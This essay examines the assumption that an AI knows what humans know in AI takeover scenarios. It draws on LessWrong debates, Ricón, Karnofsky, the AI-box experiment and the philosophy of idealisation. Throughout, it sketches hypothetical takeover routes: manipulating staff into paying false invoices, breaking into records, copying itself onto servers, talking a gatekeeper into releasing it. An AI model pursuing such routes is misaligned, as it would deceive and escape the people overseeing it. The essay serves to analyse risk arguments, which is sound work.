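# Assuming That an AI Knows What Humans Know: Fair and Unfair Assumptions in AI Risk Scenarios

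## What the dispute is about

Arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous often use a risk scenario, a sequence of events that leads from a technology to a harm. In many of these scenarios, an AI wins people over, outmanoeuvres an organisation or invents something new, which requires it to know a great deal about the human world. The knowledge assumption is the premise that the AI has this knowledge or can get it. Critics think the premise takes for granted something that would be hard to achieve. Defenders think it is reasonable, or that nothing important depends on it. The dispute is partly about AI and partly about what a person may assume when describing a technology that nobody has built yet.

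### A request for scenarios

An early dispute over such scenarios took place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. It began with *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014), which Katja Grace wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI. Grace asked for ways an AI could go from an internet-connected computer to controlling substantial physical resources or manufacturing capacity. She wanted suggestions that were plausible given technology that "normal scientists would expect in the next 15 years" and that relied as little as possible on quantum computers or advanced nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule. She also welcomed partial suggestions.

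She wanted the list for two reasons. People who understand the possible routes can prepare for them, and a concrete, plausible picture of disaster probably motivates people more than an abstract argument does. She also said that people can reason a lot about AI takeover without a particular scenario in mind, so she did not regard the scenarios as the foundation of the case. But preparing people and motivating them require rather different lists. Someone preparing a defence needs to know the likely routes, including the dull ones, and every error weakens the defence, while someone motivating an audience needs a story the audience will believe.

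People at MIRI disagreed about the request. In the comments under *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a member of MIRI's leadership who posted as Louie denied that MIRI wanted this. He thought that soliciting such stories wasted time and gave people "a false sense that they understand things better than they do", because it focused their attention on vivid but unlikely scenarios. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, replied that he had personally asked Grace to write the post as groundwork for a project proposal, so MIRI wanted it at least in the sense that he did.

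The purpose of the list remained unclear. One reader, jimrandomh, had thought it was obviously meant for planning defences, and Louie told him to be less sure. Another, Mestroyer, suspected that MIRI believed defence was impossible and wanted an easier way to convince people of that. Louie agreed that this was probably why Grace was collecting ideas, but added that she did not speak for all of MIRI.

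Louie's objection is strongest against using scenarios to motivate people. Every detail added to a story is another thing that must come true, so a detailed story is never more probable than its outcome alone, yet the detail makes the story easier to believe. The objection is weaker against using scenarios to prepare, because rehearsing for an event can be worthwhile even if the event will probably never happen.

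### How did it come to know that?

Some readers complained about missing steps in the stories, and a few questioned the AI's knowledge in particular. "What's its initial knowledge state?" one of them asked. Another wrote that the idea of an AI understanding human motivation and becoming a skilled manipulator was "already too far-fetched". A third asked why an AI with internet access should be any worse at manipulation than the best humans, though he accepted that an AI shut off from people might have too little contact with them to learn what moves them. In the later dispute, critics still ask how the AI in a scenario came to know enough to persuade, plan or invent as it does.

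One anonymous participant tried to settle the matter with a "no magic" rule, under which the AI could do only the sorts of things that a human could plausibly do. The participant began by granting the AI every skill that any human has ever had, an assumption another reader dismissed as fantasy. The wider demand is that a scenario give its AI nothing, whether knowledge, technology, luck or human error, that its author has not accounted for. This can be called a no-cheating rule, although nobody in the 2014 discussion used that name.

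"Knowledge" here conflates three things, which together make up detailed human knowledge. The first is knowledge of recorded facts and skills, such as how to balance a chemical equation. The second is knowledge of how people think and behave, for instance that they are slow to abandon a plan they have announced publicly. The third is knowledge of particular people, places and organisations, such as which clerk at a certain shipping firm approves the invoices. A scenario may need all three or only some. An AI that designs a new material can make a lot of progress with knowledge of chemistry, while an AI that persuades that clerk to pay a false invoice has to know something about clerks in general and about this one.

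Critics have objected to different assumptions. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a 2015 farewell post that mainly criticized the forum for mistaking thought experiments for evidence, accepted that an AI could speed up medical research and nanotechnology, but suggested that it might still be "utterly befuddled by social conventions" simply because nobody had programmed it for social intelligence. Another participant in that discussion thought that people who warned of AI risk came close to treating a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) as omniscient, because they expected it to build an accurate model of the world, including human psychology, from very little observation. A defender asked him for a single statement by a MIRI researcher that required anything so extreme, rather than an AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees.

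### Claims that begin with "if"

In the 2014 thread, someone compared Grace's request to a government asking experts for worst-case scenarios. A sceptic replied that such exercises usually start with "a long list of things they are conditional on", which the stories lacked.

A conditional claim has the form "if A, then B", and someone can make it without claiming that A is true. "If the bridge closes, the journey takes two hours" can be correct in a year when the bridge never closes. A stipulation is something that people take as given for the sake of an argument, without showing that it is true. For example, the organisers of a fire drill stipulate a fire on the third floor. They need no evidence of a fire to do this, and the drill gives them no reason to believe there was one.

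People easily lose track of the difference between doubting a premise and refusing to reason from it. A participant called dougclow argued in 2014 that an AI smarter than humans, granting that one could exist, would deceive people far more successfully than the best human deceivers do. When pressed on the premise, he said that it was not his and that he doubted it, certainly for the near term. He said that whether anyone could soon build an AI with advanced social intelligence was "a separate question from the one asked". The reader who found the knowledge assumption too far-fetched wanted to argue about that question. Both doubted the premise, but they disagreed about whether it was worth reasoning from.

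Probability theory has a notation for this. P(A) is the probability that A happens. P(A|B), read "the probability of A given B", is the probability that A happens in the cases where B does. Suppose that it rains on 20 days out of 100, and that the train runs late on 10 of those 20. Then P(late|rain) is 10/20, or 0.5, however rarely it rains. Multiplication shows how often both things happen together:

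P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A|B)

For the train this gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or ten days in a hundred.

Jimrandomh used this reasoning against Louie. He gave a probability of 0.3 that the AI's intelligence would fall within or below the human range, and 0.6 that such an AI would have to work to a tight deadline before humans destroyed it. The chance of both is 0.18, and in those cases he thought somewhat better defences could change the outcome. The 0.3 and 0.6 are guesses, but they show where he and Louie disagreed. A list of routes is of little use to a defender if the AI is certain to be far beyond human ability, but it may be worth having if there is a fair chance that it is not.

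The same arithmetic applies to the knowledge assumption. Write K for the assumption and H for the harm:

P(H) = P(K) × P(H|K) + P(not K) × P(H|not K)

When a scenario assumes that an AI has certain knowledge (K), a reader can learn from it only about the probability of harm given that knowledge, P(H|K). Suppose, for illustration, that P(H|K) is 0.5, and ignore any harm that could occur without K. The overall probability of harm is then 1 per cent if P(K) is 0.02 and 45 per cent if P(K) is 0.9. The same scenario is compatible with both results because it assumes K and so gives no information about P(K).

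The economist Bryan Caplan ran into a version of this problem at Econlib (2016). Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had written of "the possibility" that AIs would gain capability very rapidly. Caplan answered that, taken literally, this possibility exists in every scenario, and wished Yudkowsky had given an unconditional probability, P(A) rather than P(A given B), with a time frame. It is fair to ask this of a forecaster, but less fair to ask it of someone who has made only a conditional claim, as long as that person doesn't then talk as though the condition had come true.

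An author can show critics what to dispute by clearly stating the assumptions behind a scenario. Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, listed three assumptions before telling her story, including that the company building the AI makes only a naive effort at safety. She called the story very unlikely to happen in its exact form, but argued that a more realistic version would not change her main conclusions unless it altered one of the three assumptions.

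### Conditions that go unstated

Many authors are less explicit. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, meaning threats on the scale of human extinction. Among other things, they asked which background conditions the authors discussed: the chips, money, institutions and politics on which any route to an uncontrollable AI depends. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of scholarly literature, on 27 September 2024 and found 233 items, including 45 duplicates. They cut the remaining 188 to 110 after reading the abstracts, and to 81 after closer reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

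The reviewers found that almost none of the papers adequately considered such conditions. Authors typically treated AI as a stand-alone agent whose capabilities simply rise. The few exceptions included a paper on the physical and economic limits to growth in computing, and another on the power of large technology companies. The reviewers noticed that authors who discussed machine consciousness similarly tended to assume it instead of showing how a machine could come to have it.

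Bareis and colleagues describe the danger with a phrase from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". A writer starts with "if this technology arrives" and moves on to what people would then have to do, and by the end the reader is weighing those duties as if the technology were about to arrive. In the notation above, P(H|K) has replaced P(H) without any argument for the substitution.

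The review is good evidence that authors in this field often leave premises unstated and that other scholars now criticize them for it, though an unstated premise may still be true. It is weaker evidence about the knowledge assumption, because the reviewers asked about material, economic and social background conditions and did not separately check whether authors explained how an AI would come to understand people. (One paper they quote expects a dangerous system to surpass humans at persuasion, along with planning, hacking and science.) They report "almost no contribution" without giving a count. They acknowledge that the two indexes miss part of the field, and they note an earlier finding that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so the scenarios that started the dispute mostly fall outside their sample. They also have a position of their own, since they want policymakers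 to turn from the most extreme possible outcomes to the ways AI is embedded in society now.

### The main positions

Four views of the knowledge assumption recur. Some people think it is illegitimate, because an author who merely stipulates the AI's knowledge skips the step that is in doubt. Others accept it if the author states it openly, since readers then know that the claim is conditional. A third group thinks there is no longer anything to assume, because anyone can observe the knowledge in existing AI systems. A fourth thinks the question matters little, because the case for caution does not depend on any one scenario. This last view is close to Grace's remark about reasoning without a particular picture.

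A person can hold several of these positions at once. Someone can accept a declared assumption, treating the scenario as a claim about P(H|K), and also point to existing systems to argue that P(K) is high. The sharper disagreement is between people who would reject a scenario for what it leaves unexplained and people who would keep it and argue about P(K). P(K) may also depend on the kind of knowledge. Proof that an AI has mastered textbook chemistry, for example, is not much evidence that it knows who signs the invoices at a given firm.

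## What a rule against cheating forbids

People who demand that a scenario not cheat often mean different things, so an author can satisfy one critic but not another. For example, Grace's 2014 request limited the AI's technology but not its knowledge. The "no magic" rule limited what the AI could do but didn't cover how it had learned to do it.

### Five prohibitions

A rule against cheating includes at least five separate prohibitions. Each row of the table gives an invented sentence that breaks one of them and a rewritten version that follows it.

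| The author may not assume | Breaks the rule | Keeps the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A breach of physical law | The AI's copies on Earth and Mars confer without delay. | The copies exchange messages, each of which takes between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. |
| Technology beyond a stated date (here, 2028) | Robots that can do any human job run the AI's factory. | Two hundred hired workers run the factory and believe they work for an ordinary company. |
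| Knowledge without a source | The AI knows that a clerk approves Friday's invoices unread. | The AI has read the clerk's emails, in which she admits to approving Friday's invoices unread. |
| Unlimited time, money or computing | The AI compares every possible plan and picks the best. | The AI spends a week and $40,000 of rented computing on comparing 300 plans. |
| Convenient human mistakes | Nobody checks the AI's activity logs. | One engineer checks the logs of eleven systems and gets to this one every second Monday. |

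The added detail gives a critic something to investigate, such as whether the AI could get into the firm's email, but it does not make the rewritten sentences more likely to come true.

Alone, the ban on breaking physical law excludes very little. In *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), an essay on his blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón suspected that people trained in mathematics, philosophy or computer science tend to think that anything the laws of physics allow is achievable with enough knowledge. He put himself closer to the engineers, who expect physics to rule out more than anyone can prove from first principles. For example, there is a theoretical limit to how much computation a given volume of matter can perform, but a real machine also has to get rid of heat and move data in and out. A scenario that stays within the theoretical limit may still depend on a machine that nobody could build.

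The ban on convenient mistakes needs care, because people do make mistakes. Ricón recalled that hackers broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017 and reached data on 147 million people, and that the company took more than two months to notice. This is a precedent for a scenario in which one large company overlooks an intruder for two months, but it gives much less support to a scenario that needs five companies to be that slow. If each company independently had a one-in-five chance of such a lapse, the chance of all five lapsing would be 1 in 3,125.

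### Sceptics have to account for their assumptions too

An author can cheat in the same ways when writing a scenario that ends well. "The engineers notice every deception and shut the AI down in time" assumes convenient human competence without explaining it, just as "nobody checks the logs" assumes a mistake without explaining it. The author could fix this by describing who watches the AI, what they can see and how quickly they can act. To support "The AI never learns how people think", the author would need to explain either how someone keeps the relevant material away from the AI or why the AI can't learn from it.

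*Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* gives two reasons to expect a socially inept AI. It would not be programmed for social intelligence, and humans are so heavily optimised for social intelligence that a machine would not easily learn it. Another participant in the 2015 debate replied that the makers of a specialised AI might feel safe enough to give it internet access, and that it could learn about language and psychology there. The sceptical scenario therefore also assumed that the AI would have no access to this material for as long as it ran.

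*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by AI Futures Project, applies much the same rule to hopeful stories about policy proposals. The group, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, wants people to try writing down a plausible scenario in which their proposal makes the world better. It thinks many proposals fail this test.

The group's later scenario, *AI 2040*, drew a similar complaint. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objected that a scenario meant to test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". By Friedman's account, the scenario's authors call their plan a recommendation rather than a forecast, and individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. They also estimate a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement it relies on would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.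 These figures weaken the charge of cheating, since the group declared the condition and estimated how likely it was. The scenario can still help to test whether the policy would work once governments had adopted it, but not whether they would adopt it.

GO-Science, the British government's science office, made a plainly artificial assumption for a similar purpose. The five narratives in its *AI Scenarios 2030* leave out any policy intervention by the UK government so that officials can use them to develop and test policies. Readers need not take this as a prediction that the government will do nothing.

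A sceptic who says only that the case for danger has not persuaded him does not need to offer a scenario, because he makes no claim about how events will go. But if he says that the harm will not happen, he needs to explain what prevents it.

### Arguing from fewer premises

Ricón took the case for danger seriously and applied the rule to it. He divided the usual argument into three claims: people will build advanced AI, it will end up competing with humanity for resources, and it will win. He found little detailed writing about the third claim, which authors tended to assert by pointing to self-replicating nanotechnology, superhuman manipulation or recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own ability to improve itself.

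In his essay, Ricón tried to leave out powers that he suspected ran into physical limits. His AI cannot build nanomachines more capable than those found in biology, and there are no discoveries left that would radically empower it. It manipulates people no better than the most skilled con artist. It can improve itself somewhat, but it starts out close to the best that anyone could build. Its advantages are that it reacts quickly, remembers everything and plans better than people.

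To show how much remained, he imagined Google with a staff who communicate telepathically, remember as much as they like and think a hundred times faster than normal. He meant this only as an analogy, but he thought such an entity could threaten humanity's existence given enough time. In one of his sketches, an AI founds a company online, hires someone to represent it in person and slowly acquires factories and robots.

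His principle was that "one should only deploy the minimal set of premises required to establish" a conclusion. Probability shows what an author gains and loses by following it. Let S stand for all the premises of a scenario taken together, and H again for the harm. Harm might also come about in some other way, so the scenario supports only a minimum:

P(H) ≥ P(S) × P(H|S)

Removing a premise usually raises P(S), because fewer things have to be true, but it may lower P(H|S), because the AI has fewer advantages. Suppose a reader gives the premises of the full argument, which include recursive self-improvement, a probability of 0.1, and the harm a probability of 0.8 if they hold. The product is 0.08. If the reduced premises have a probability of 0.5 and the harm then has a probability of 0.3, the product is 0.15. In this invented example, the less capable AI gives the reader more reason to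 worry. Showing that recursive self-improvement is impossible would also defeat the full argument but not the reduced one.

Ricón assumed that recursive self-improvement never happens, which goes further than leaving it out. He showed what an AI could do anyway and concluded that more advanced AI would be a problem too. This conclusion follows if extra ability does not make the AI less dangerous, which is easy to accept here because he had given the AI a harmful goal.

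Ricón acknowledged that the risk from his restricted AI is "strictly smaller" than the risk from one that improves itself recursively. The danger would probably also develop more slowly. Without nanotechnology, an AI needs either human cooperation or a good number of general-purpose robots, and Ricón doubted that anyone could engineer great robots without trial and error and experts on the spot. People would have more time to notice and more places to intervene. This is partly why he put so much hope in computer security, biosecurity and other ways of making society harder to attack. One reviewer of his draft was unconvinced, and compared this to dealing with the risks of self-driving cars by building taller highway barriers.

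Ricón's smaller argument still assumes a lot. He stipulated that advanced AI arrives, that every safeguard fails and that someone has given the AI the goal of making Earth inhospitable to life. He said he was not estimating how likely such an AI was or asking whether ordinary goals could lead to the same result. He also kept the knowledge assumption. His AI may start with all the public data that exists when it is created, and by definition it models the world far more accurately than any human, at least in the areas that matter for competing over resources.

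An AI could plausibly learn recorded facts and much about how people behave from public data. Ricón usually gave a source for the AI's knowledge of particular people. In one sketch, the AI breaks into a department store's records and recognises a customer as a key person in the American nuclear chain of command, a connection an ordinary hacker might miss. The knowledge comes from the store's records and the AI's memory, so the sketch is consistent with the third rule in the table, though the break-in is a separate assumption.

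Authors and readers may also disagree about what counts as a premise. Ricón shared the three assumptions Cotra listed for her scenario, but he questioned her next step, in which the AI comes to understand that it is a model in training. Cotra treated this as a likely consequence of those assumptions. Ricón regarded it as an additional, doubtful premise, although he said the rest of her analysis followed if one granted it.

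### Human ability in large numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that each AI could do only what a human can do when working remotely from a computer. He argued that the danger comes from how many such AIs there could be.

He took his figures from a report by Cotra on how much computing a human-level AI would need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation. Karnofsky assumed that training the AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing the first by the second gives the running time that the same amount of computing would buy:

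10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

Whoever had trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thought the copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, which could increase their number into the billions.

Karnofsky showed his working, so Ricón could check it against the rule on unlimited computing. He objected that Karnofsky had counted operations but not memory. A computer has to load a model before running it, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, takes up about 350 gigabytes. Ricón reckoned that it was trained on 1,024 processors with up to 32 gigabytes each, enough to hold about 90 copies. Counting operations alone would suggest roughly 100,000. He allowed for a hundredfold improvement over 90,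 which is still far below several hundred million. But his correction omits that a single loaded model can serve many users at once, so 90 copies could do the work of far more than 90 people, and the true figure depends on both memory and operations.

Ricón did not think the mistake ruined the conclusion, because his argument had never needed a population of AIs. He thought one well-organised mass of computing with at least human-level intelligence was enough, given its speed, memory and planning. Karnofsky did not assume superhuman planning but needed a great many AIs willing to cooperate with one another, whereas Ricón needed only one AI but gave it abilities beyond any human's.

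Karnofsky was also open about assuming a motive. He asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and left the question of why to later posts. He thought the ability to overthrow humanity was reason enough to worry, and that anyone about to create an AI with that ability should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous. His argument gives people a reason to examine the assumption about motive, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

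Karnofsky was more careful about assuming human mistakes. In his main version, companies run huge numbers of AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, so the story does not depend on everyone being foolish. He also considered a world in which people deliberately run only a few AIs, and argued that a single one might still break into enough servers to start copying itself. Both versions depend on his impression that security holes are widespread. He still assumed human-level AI a year later in a podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023).

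Calling an AI "human-level" assumes that it knows some things, but the assumption is fairly modest. An AI that can replace a remote worker must have the facts and skills of the job and a working sense of how colleagues behave. It need not know who approves the invoices at a particular firm, and would have to find out as a new employee does.

### The AI-box experiment

The best-known attempt to support one of these assumptions with a trial began with an argument about confining a dangerous AI. Some people told Yudkowsky that developers could keep it in sealed hardware, able only to exchange text with a human gatekeeper, and that nothing it wrote could persuade the gatekeeper to release it. Yudkowsky proposed a game in which he would play the AI and the sceptic would play the gatekeeper. They would talk privately by text for at least two hours, and the sceptic would win a small sum for not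 letting him out. He played twice in 2002, for $10 and then $20, and both gatekeepers released him. After people offered much larger stakes, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two.

The game was meant as an existence proof, which shows that something is possible but not how likely it is. It was a response to the claim that no amount of social skill would be enough. Because that claim covers every possible conversation, one release refutes it, and if a human can sometimes manage it, nobody can rule it out for something more skilled. Yudkowsky described the results as strictly anecdotal evidence.

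After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a protocol under which the gatekeeper must stay engaged in the conversation and cannot consult friends. If the gatekeeper runs a simulated test on the AI, the person playing the AI decides the result. One critic complained in 2015 that these rules favoured the AI's side and had nothing to do with how anyone would really confine one. A real gatekeeper could walk away or ask a colleague. Other rules favour the gatekeeper. The person playing the AI cannot offer a real bribe and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily agrees to release the AI. That player is also merely human and may have only two hours.

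The secrecy is harder to defend. Neither player may reveal what happened in the conversation unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason was that people who read a transcript would say they would have held out, and would learn nothing. But without a transcript, nobody else can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in for reasons that would apply to a real AI or because of something peculiar to the game. Readers learn the outcome but not the step that led to it, which is what a no-cheating rule is supposed to prevent. Someone later suggested that a trusted third party could read the logs and report on this without publishing them.

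The results are even weaker evidence of how often persuasion would work. Yudkowsky's three wins in five games are not a random sample, because he chose his opponents and the stakes changed. After beating one gatekeeper, Tuxedage played two more games to find out whether the win had come from skill or luck, and lost both (*AI Box Experiment Update #3*). Even a low success rate could matter if an AI had many attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But other safeguards could make attempts rarer. One gatekeeper who had released Yudkowsky later supported confinement, and thought the games showed neither that Yudkowsky was inhumanly persuasive nor that confinement would fail.

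If the players reported the outcomes honestly, the games refute the claim that nobody could be talked into letting the AI out. They are poor evidence of how a laboratory with several gatekeepers and time to think would act. Ricón doubted that an organisation that knew what it had built would release it, and offered $1,000 to anyone who could convince him that arbitrary people who knew the arguments about AI risk would do so. He also thought the question mattered little, because a real AI would more likely be online already, pretending to be a person.

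### What a list of routes leaves out

A no-cheating rule may exclude what a more capable agent would find. Someone in the tenth century listing ways to cool a room would not have thought of air conditioning, and a ban on unexplained technology would have kept it off the list. Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for being confident that a very intelligent agent will reach its goal while having little idea how. A beginner playing a chess master is in a similar position, expecting to lose without foreseeing the moves. On this view, a scenario that uses only methods its author can explain will leave out the ones that matter most.

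Ricón accepted some of this. He pointed to a phone attack discovered in 2021, in which the attackers had built a working computer out of the instructions for decoding an old image format. Hardly anyone would have listed that as a possible attack beforehand. He expected more such surprises in software and games, where causes have reliable effects and an AI can test its ideas easily, but not in politics or persuasion. He was very sceptical of a story in which an AI starts a civil war in Brazil by throwing cupcakes at a puppy, because he doubted that anyone could build so accurate a model of the world. He replied to the air conditioning example that people now roughly know the laws of physics, which they did not in the tenth century.

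Dropping the rule altogether would be worse. An author could then have an AI achieve anything by saying that a sufficiently capable AI will find a way, without explaining how. Another author could say the same of an AI that protects people and reach the opposite conclusion, and readers would have no reason to believe either story.

An author can instead admit surprises as a separate premise. Let L mean that one of the listed routes leads to harm, and U that some unlisted route does. Then:

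P(H) = P(L) + P(not L) × P(U|not L)

If the listed routes have a 0.05 chance of succeeding, and the unlisted ones have a 0.2 chance when the listed ones fail, the total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.24. Most of that risk comes from routes nobody has described, so a critic should ask how the author arrived at the 0.2. For an attack on software, the author might base it on how often intruders have got in by a route the defenders had not considered. It is much harder to see what record the author could use for a new way of manipulating people.

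## When an unrealistic assumption is allowed in a model

A strict rule against unrealistic assumptions would exclude much of ordinary science. Physicists calculate the Earth's orbit as though the planet were a single point, and economists describe markets in which every buyer knows every price. These are idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods or simplifications that keep a model workable. Philosophers of science have long argued about when scientists are entitled to use them. That debate is relevant here because the assumption that an AI understands people may also be an idealisation.

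### Judging a theory by its predictions

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of unrealistic assumptions in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. Critics had complained that economists treat firms as if they calculated exactly how to maximise profit, which real managers don't do. Friedman answered that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

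He used the law of falling bodies as an example. In a vacuum, an object dropped from rest falls a distance s in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity:

s = ½gt²

The formula for an object falling in a vacuum gives a distance of about 44 metres after three seconds. It works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof, even though the ball falls through air, but it fails badly for a feather. The air pressure is the same in both cases, so measuring it isn't enough to show whether it is safe to assume a vacuum, and someone would have to drop something to find out.

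Friedman also wrote that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". The philosopher Uskali Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, points out that this can't be a general rule. A theory that assumed infinite air pressure, or firms that try to maximise their losses, would be even more unrealistic but no better. Mäki also finds a milder view in Friedman's essay, that an assumption must be a good enough approximation for the purpose and that the way to find out whether it is good enough is to test the theory's predictions.

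Even a correct prediction may not be enough to justify an unrealistic assumption. Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, recounts an objection from the economist Tony Lawson. Someone who assumes that all polar bears eat snow, and that everything that eats snow is white, will correctly predict that polar bears are white without having learned anything about them.

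Another of Friedman's examples is closer to the knowledge assumption. He thought one could predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player knew the relevant mathematics, whether or not he did. Similarly, an author might say that an AI only has to act as if it understood people. This answers the objection that a machine doesn't really understand anyone, since a clerk tricked into paying a false invoice has paid it whether or not the AI understood him. But Friedman could be confident about the billiard player because people had watched him play. If the AI in a scenario hasn't been built, nobody has watched it persuade anyone, so the author needs a justification other than a record of successful predictions.

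### What an assumption can mean

Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, argued that Friedman had failed to distinguish three types of assumption.

A negligibility assumption is a claim that some factor has too little effect to matter, such as air resistance on a heavy ball when it is dropped. A domain assumption limits where a theory applies. The rule that a spring stretches in proportion to its load holds only up to a certain load, so a spring stretched out of shape does not refute it. A heuristic assumption is a temporary simplification that helps a scientist get started. When Newton worked out the motions of the planets, he at first ignored their pull on one another as too small to matter. As astronomers' observations improved, this assumption became a first approximation, and he developed a theory of the disturbances he had left out.

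The same sentence can express any of these. Musgrave's example, as Caamaño Alegre relates it, is "assume that the budget is balanced". An economist might mean that a government deficit would make no detectable difference to the result, that the theory covers only governments with balanced budgets, or that they will add deficits later. Evidence that deficits matter would refute the first claim but not the second, although a theory restricted to balanced budgets would be no help to a government in deficit. An economist who meant the third would have to add deficits to the theory as promised.

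Musgrave thought Friedman's slogan was false for all three types of assumption. A negligibility assumption is useful only if the effect is small. A domain assumption that hardly anything satisfies leaves a theory with little to explain and few ways to test it. A heuristic assumption has to lead to something more accurate.

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) classifies idealisations by scientists' reasons for making them. In Galilean idealisation, a scientist distorts a problem to make it solvable and expects to remove the distortion later, much like Musgrave's heuristic assumptions. In minimalist idealisation, the scientist keeps only the most important causes and has no plan to restore the rest. For example, Johann Heinrich von Thünen's nineteenth-century model of farming assumed a single city on a uniform plain, with no rivers and no trade with other cities, to isolate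 how transport costs affect what farmers grow and where. In multiple-models idealisation, scientists use several incompatible models of the same thing because no single one does everything they need. Weather forecasters do this when they compare several models of the atmosphere.

### Three readings of the knowledge assumption

Suppose an author writes that an AI understands people well enough to talk a clerk into paying a false invoice. Under Musgrave's distinctions, the author could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

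If the sentence is a negligibility assumption, it means that learning about people takes an AI so little effort that the author can leave it out. Effort here includes time, money and the risk of discovery, since an AI that reads the clerk's emails might set off an alarm. The author needs evidence of how easily comparable systems learn such things, and a reason to think that adding the learning step would barely change the outcome. Three weeks of study would hardly matter to a five-year plan, but it would matter a great deal if the company erased the AI's memory every Friday. *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth* (Mäki, 2000) distinguishes negligible effects from undetectable ones, and the author needs to claim only that the effect is negligible. That may be true of learning textbook psychology even if it is false of learning about the clerk.

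Read as a domain assumption, the sentence restricts the argument to AIs that have this knowledge. The author then needs a good argument that such an AI would cause the harm, and a description of the knowledge clear enough for others to tell which systems have it. The author doesn't need evidence that such an AI exists or that anyone will build one. Anyone applying the argument to an actual system has to test first whether the system has the knowledge.

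If the sentence is a heuristic assumption, it is a starting point that somebody has to relax later. The author could give the AI a general understanding of people but make it learn about the clerk by asking questions, some of which make her suspicious. If the AI still succeeds about as often, the assumption was a harmless convenience, but if it nearly always fails, the danger in the original scenario came from the assumption.

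*Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions* (Hindriks, 2005) follows one assumption through several decades of work on productivity. In 1957 Robert Solow measured productivity growth as the part of an economy's growth that extra labour and capital don't account for. His method required the cost of producing one more unit of output, which nobody can normally observe, so he assumed perfect competition, under which that cost equals the price. Measured this way, productivity appeared to rise in booms and fall in recessions. In the 1980s Robert Hall dropped the assumption and concluded that the pattern was at least partly spurious, because firms were charging more than the extra unit cost them. In 1995 Werner Roeger found that allowing for this margin also explained over 90 per cent of the gap between two measures of productivity that should have agreed.

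The philosopher John Earman turned the lesson into a principle that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when scientists remove the idealisations. Some philosophers have objected that this asks too much, since nobody can remove every idealisation. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, agree that nobody can, but argue that scientists can justify a model by removing some of its idealisations. In 1913 Niels Bohr modelled the hydrogen atom with an electron that obeyed Newton's laws, although it moved fast enough for relativity to make a difference. Arnold Sommerfeld soon added relativity, which refined Bohr's energy levels and accounted for finer detail in the light that hydrogen gives off. His version reduced to Bohr's for slow electrons. This gave physicists a reason to trust Bohr's simplification within certain limits, though both men still treated the proton as having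 no internal structure. By this standard, an author can learn something from relaxing the knowledge assumption even if the rest of the scenario remains crude.

Luo and Chua also discuss Angela Potochnik, who argues that scientists keep some idealisations permanently and make little effort to check their influence. Her view fits an author who holds the AI's knowledge fixed to study something else, such as whether the AI would have a motive to deceive anyone. This is a minimalist idealisation, and the author never has to relax it. But the author can't use the scenario to estimate the overall probability of harm, just as a geographer can't use von Thünen's plain to predict what farmers in a particular river valley grow.

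Comparing several scenarios helps test only the assumptions on which they differ. Ricón thinks a single superhuman planner could overpower humanity, and Karnofsky thinks a crowd of human-level AIs could. This is some reason to think that the danger doesn't depend on superhuman planning or on large numbers. But both gave their AIs a working knowledge of people, so their agreement is no evidence about an AI that lacks it.

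### From "if" to "of course"

An author can cheat by defending the knowledge assumption as a domain assumption and then using it as a negligibility assumption. Suppose someone writes that an AI with a thorough understanding of people could talk a bank's staff into handing over its payment system. If a critic asks how the AI came to understand people so well, the author can fairly reply that the argument is only about AIs that do, and needs no evidence about how hard such understanding is to acquire. But if the author later concludes that advanced AI will ruin the banks within a decade, the author is treating that difficulty as negligible, which does require evidence.

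That conclusion is about advanced AI in general, so it follows only if nearly every advanced AI will understand people that well. The author has given no reason to believe this. The author has put P(H|K) in place of P(H), the substitution that Bareis and colleagues criticized, and the ambiguity of "assume" makes the substitution easy to miss.

One can check for this ambiguity by asking what would happen to the argument if understanding people turned out to be very hard for an AI. A claim about AIs that already understand people would still hold, but a prediction about advanced AI in general would be in doubt. An author who says the difficulty would change nothing, and still makes the general prediction, is relying on both meanings. The author can fix this by narrowing the conclusion or by providing evidence that the knowledge is easy to get.

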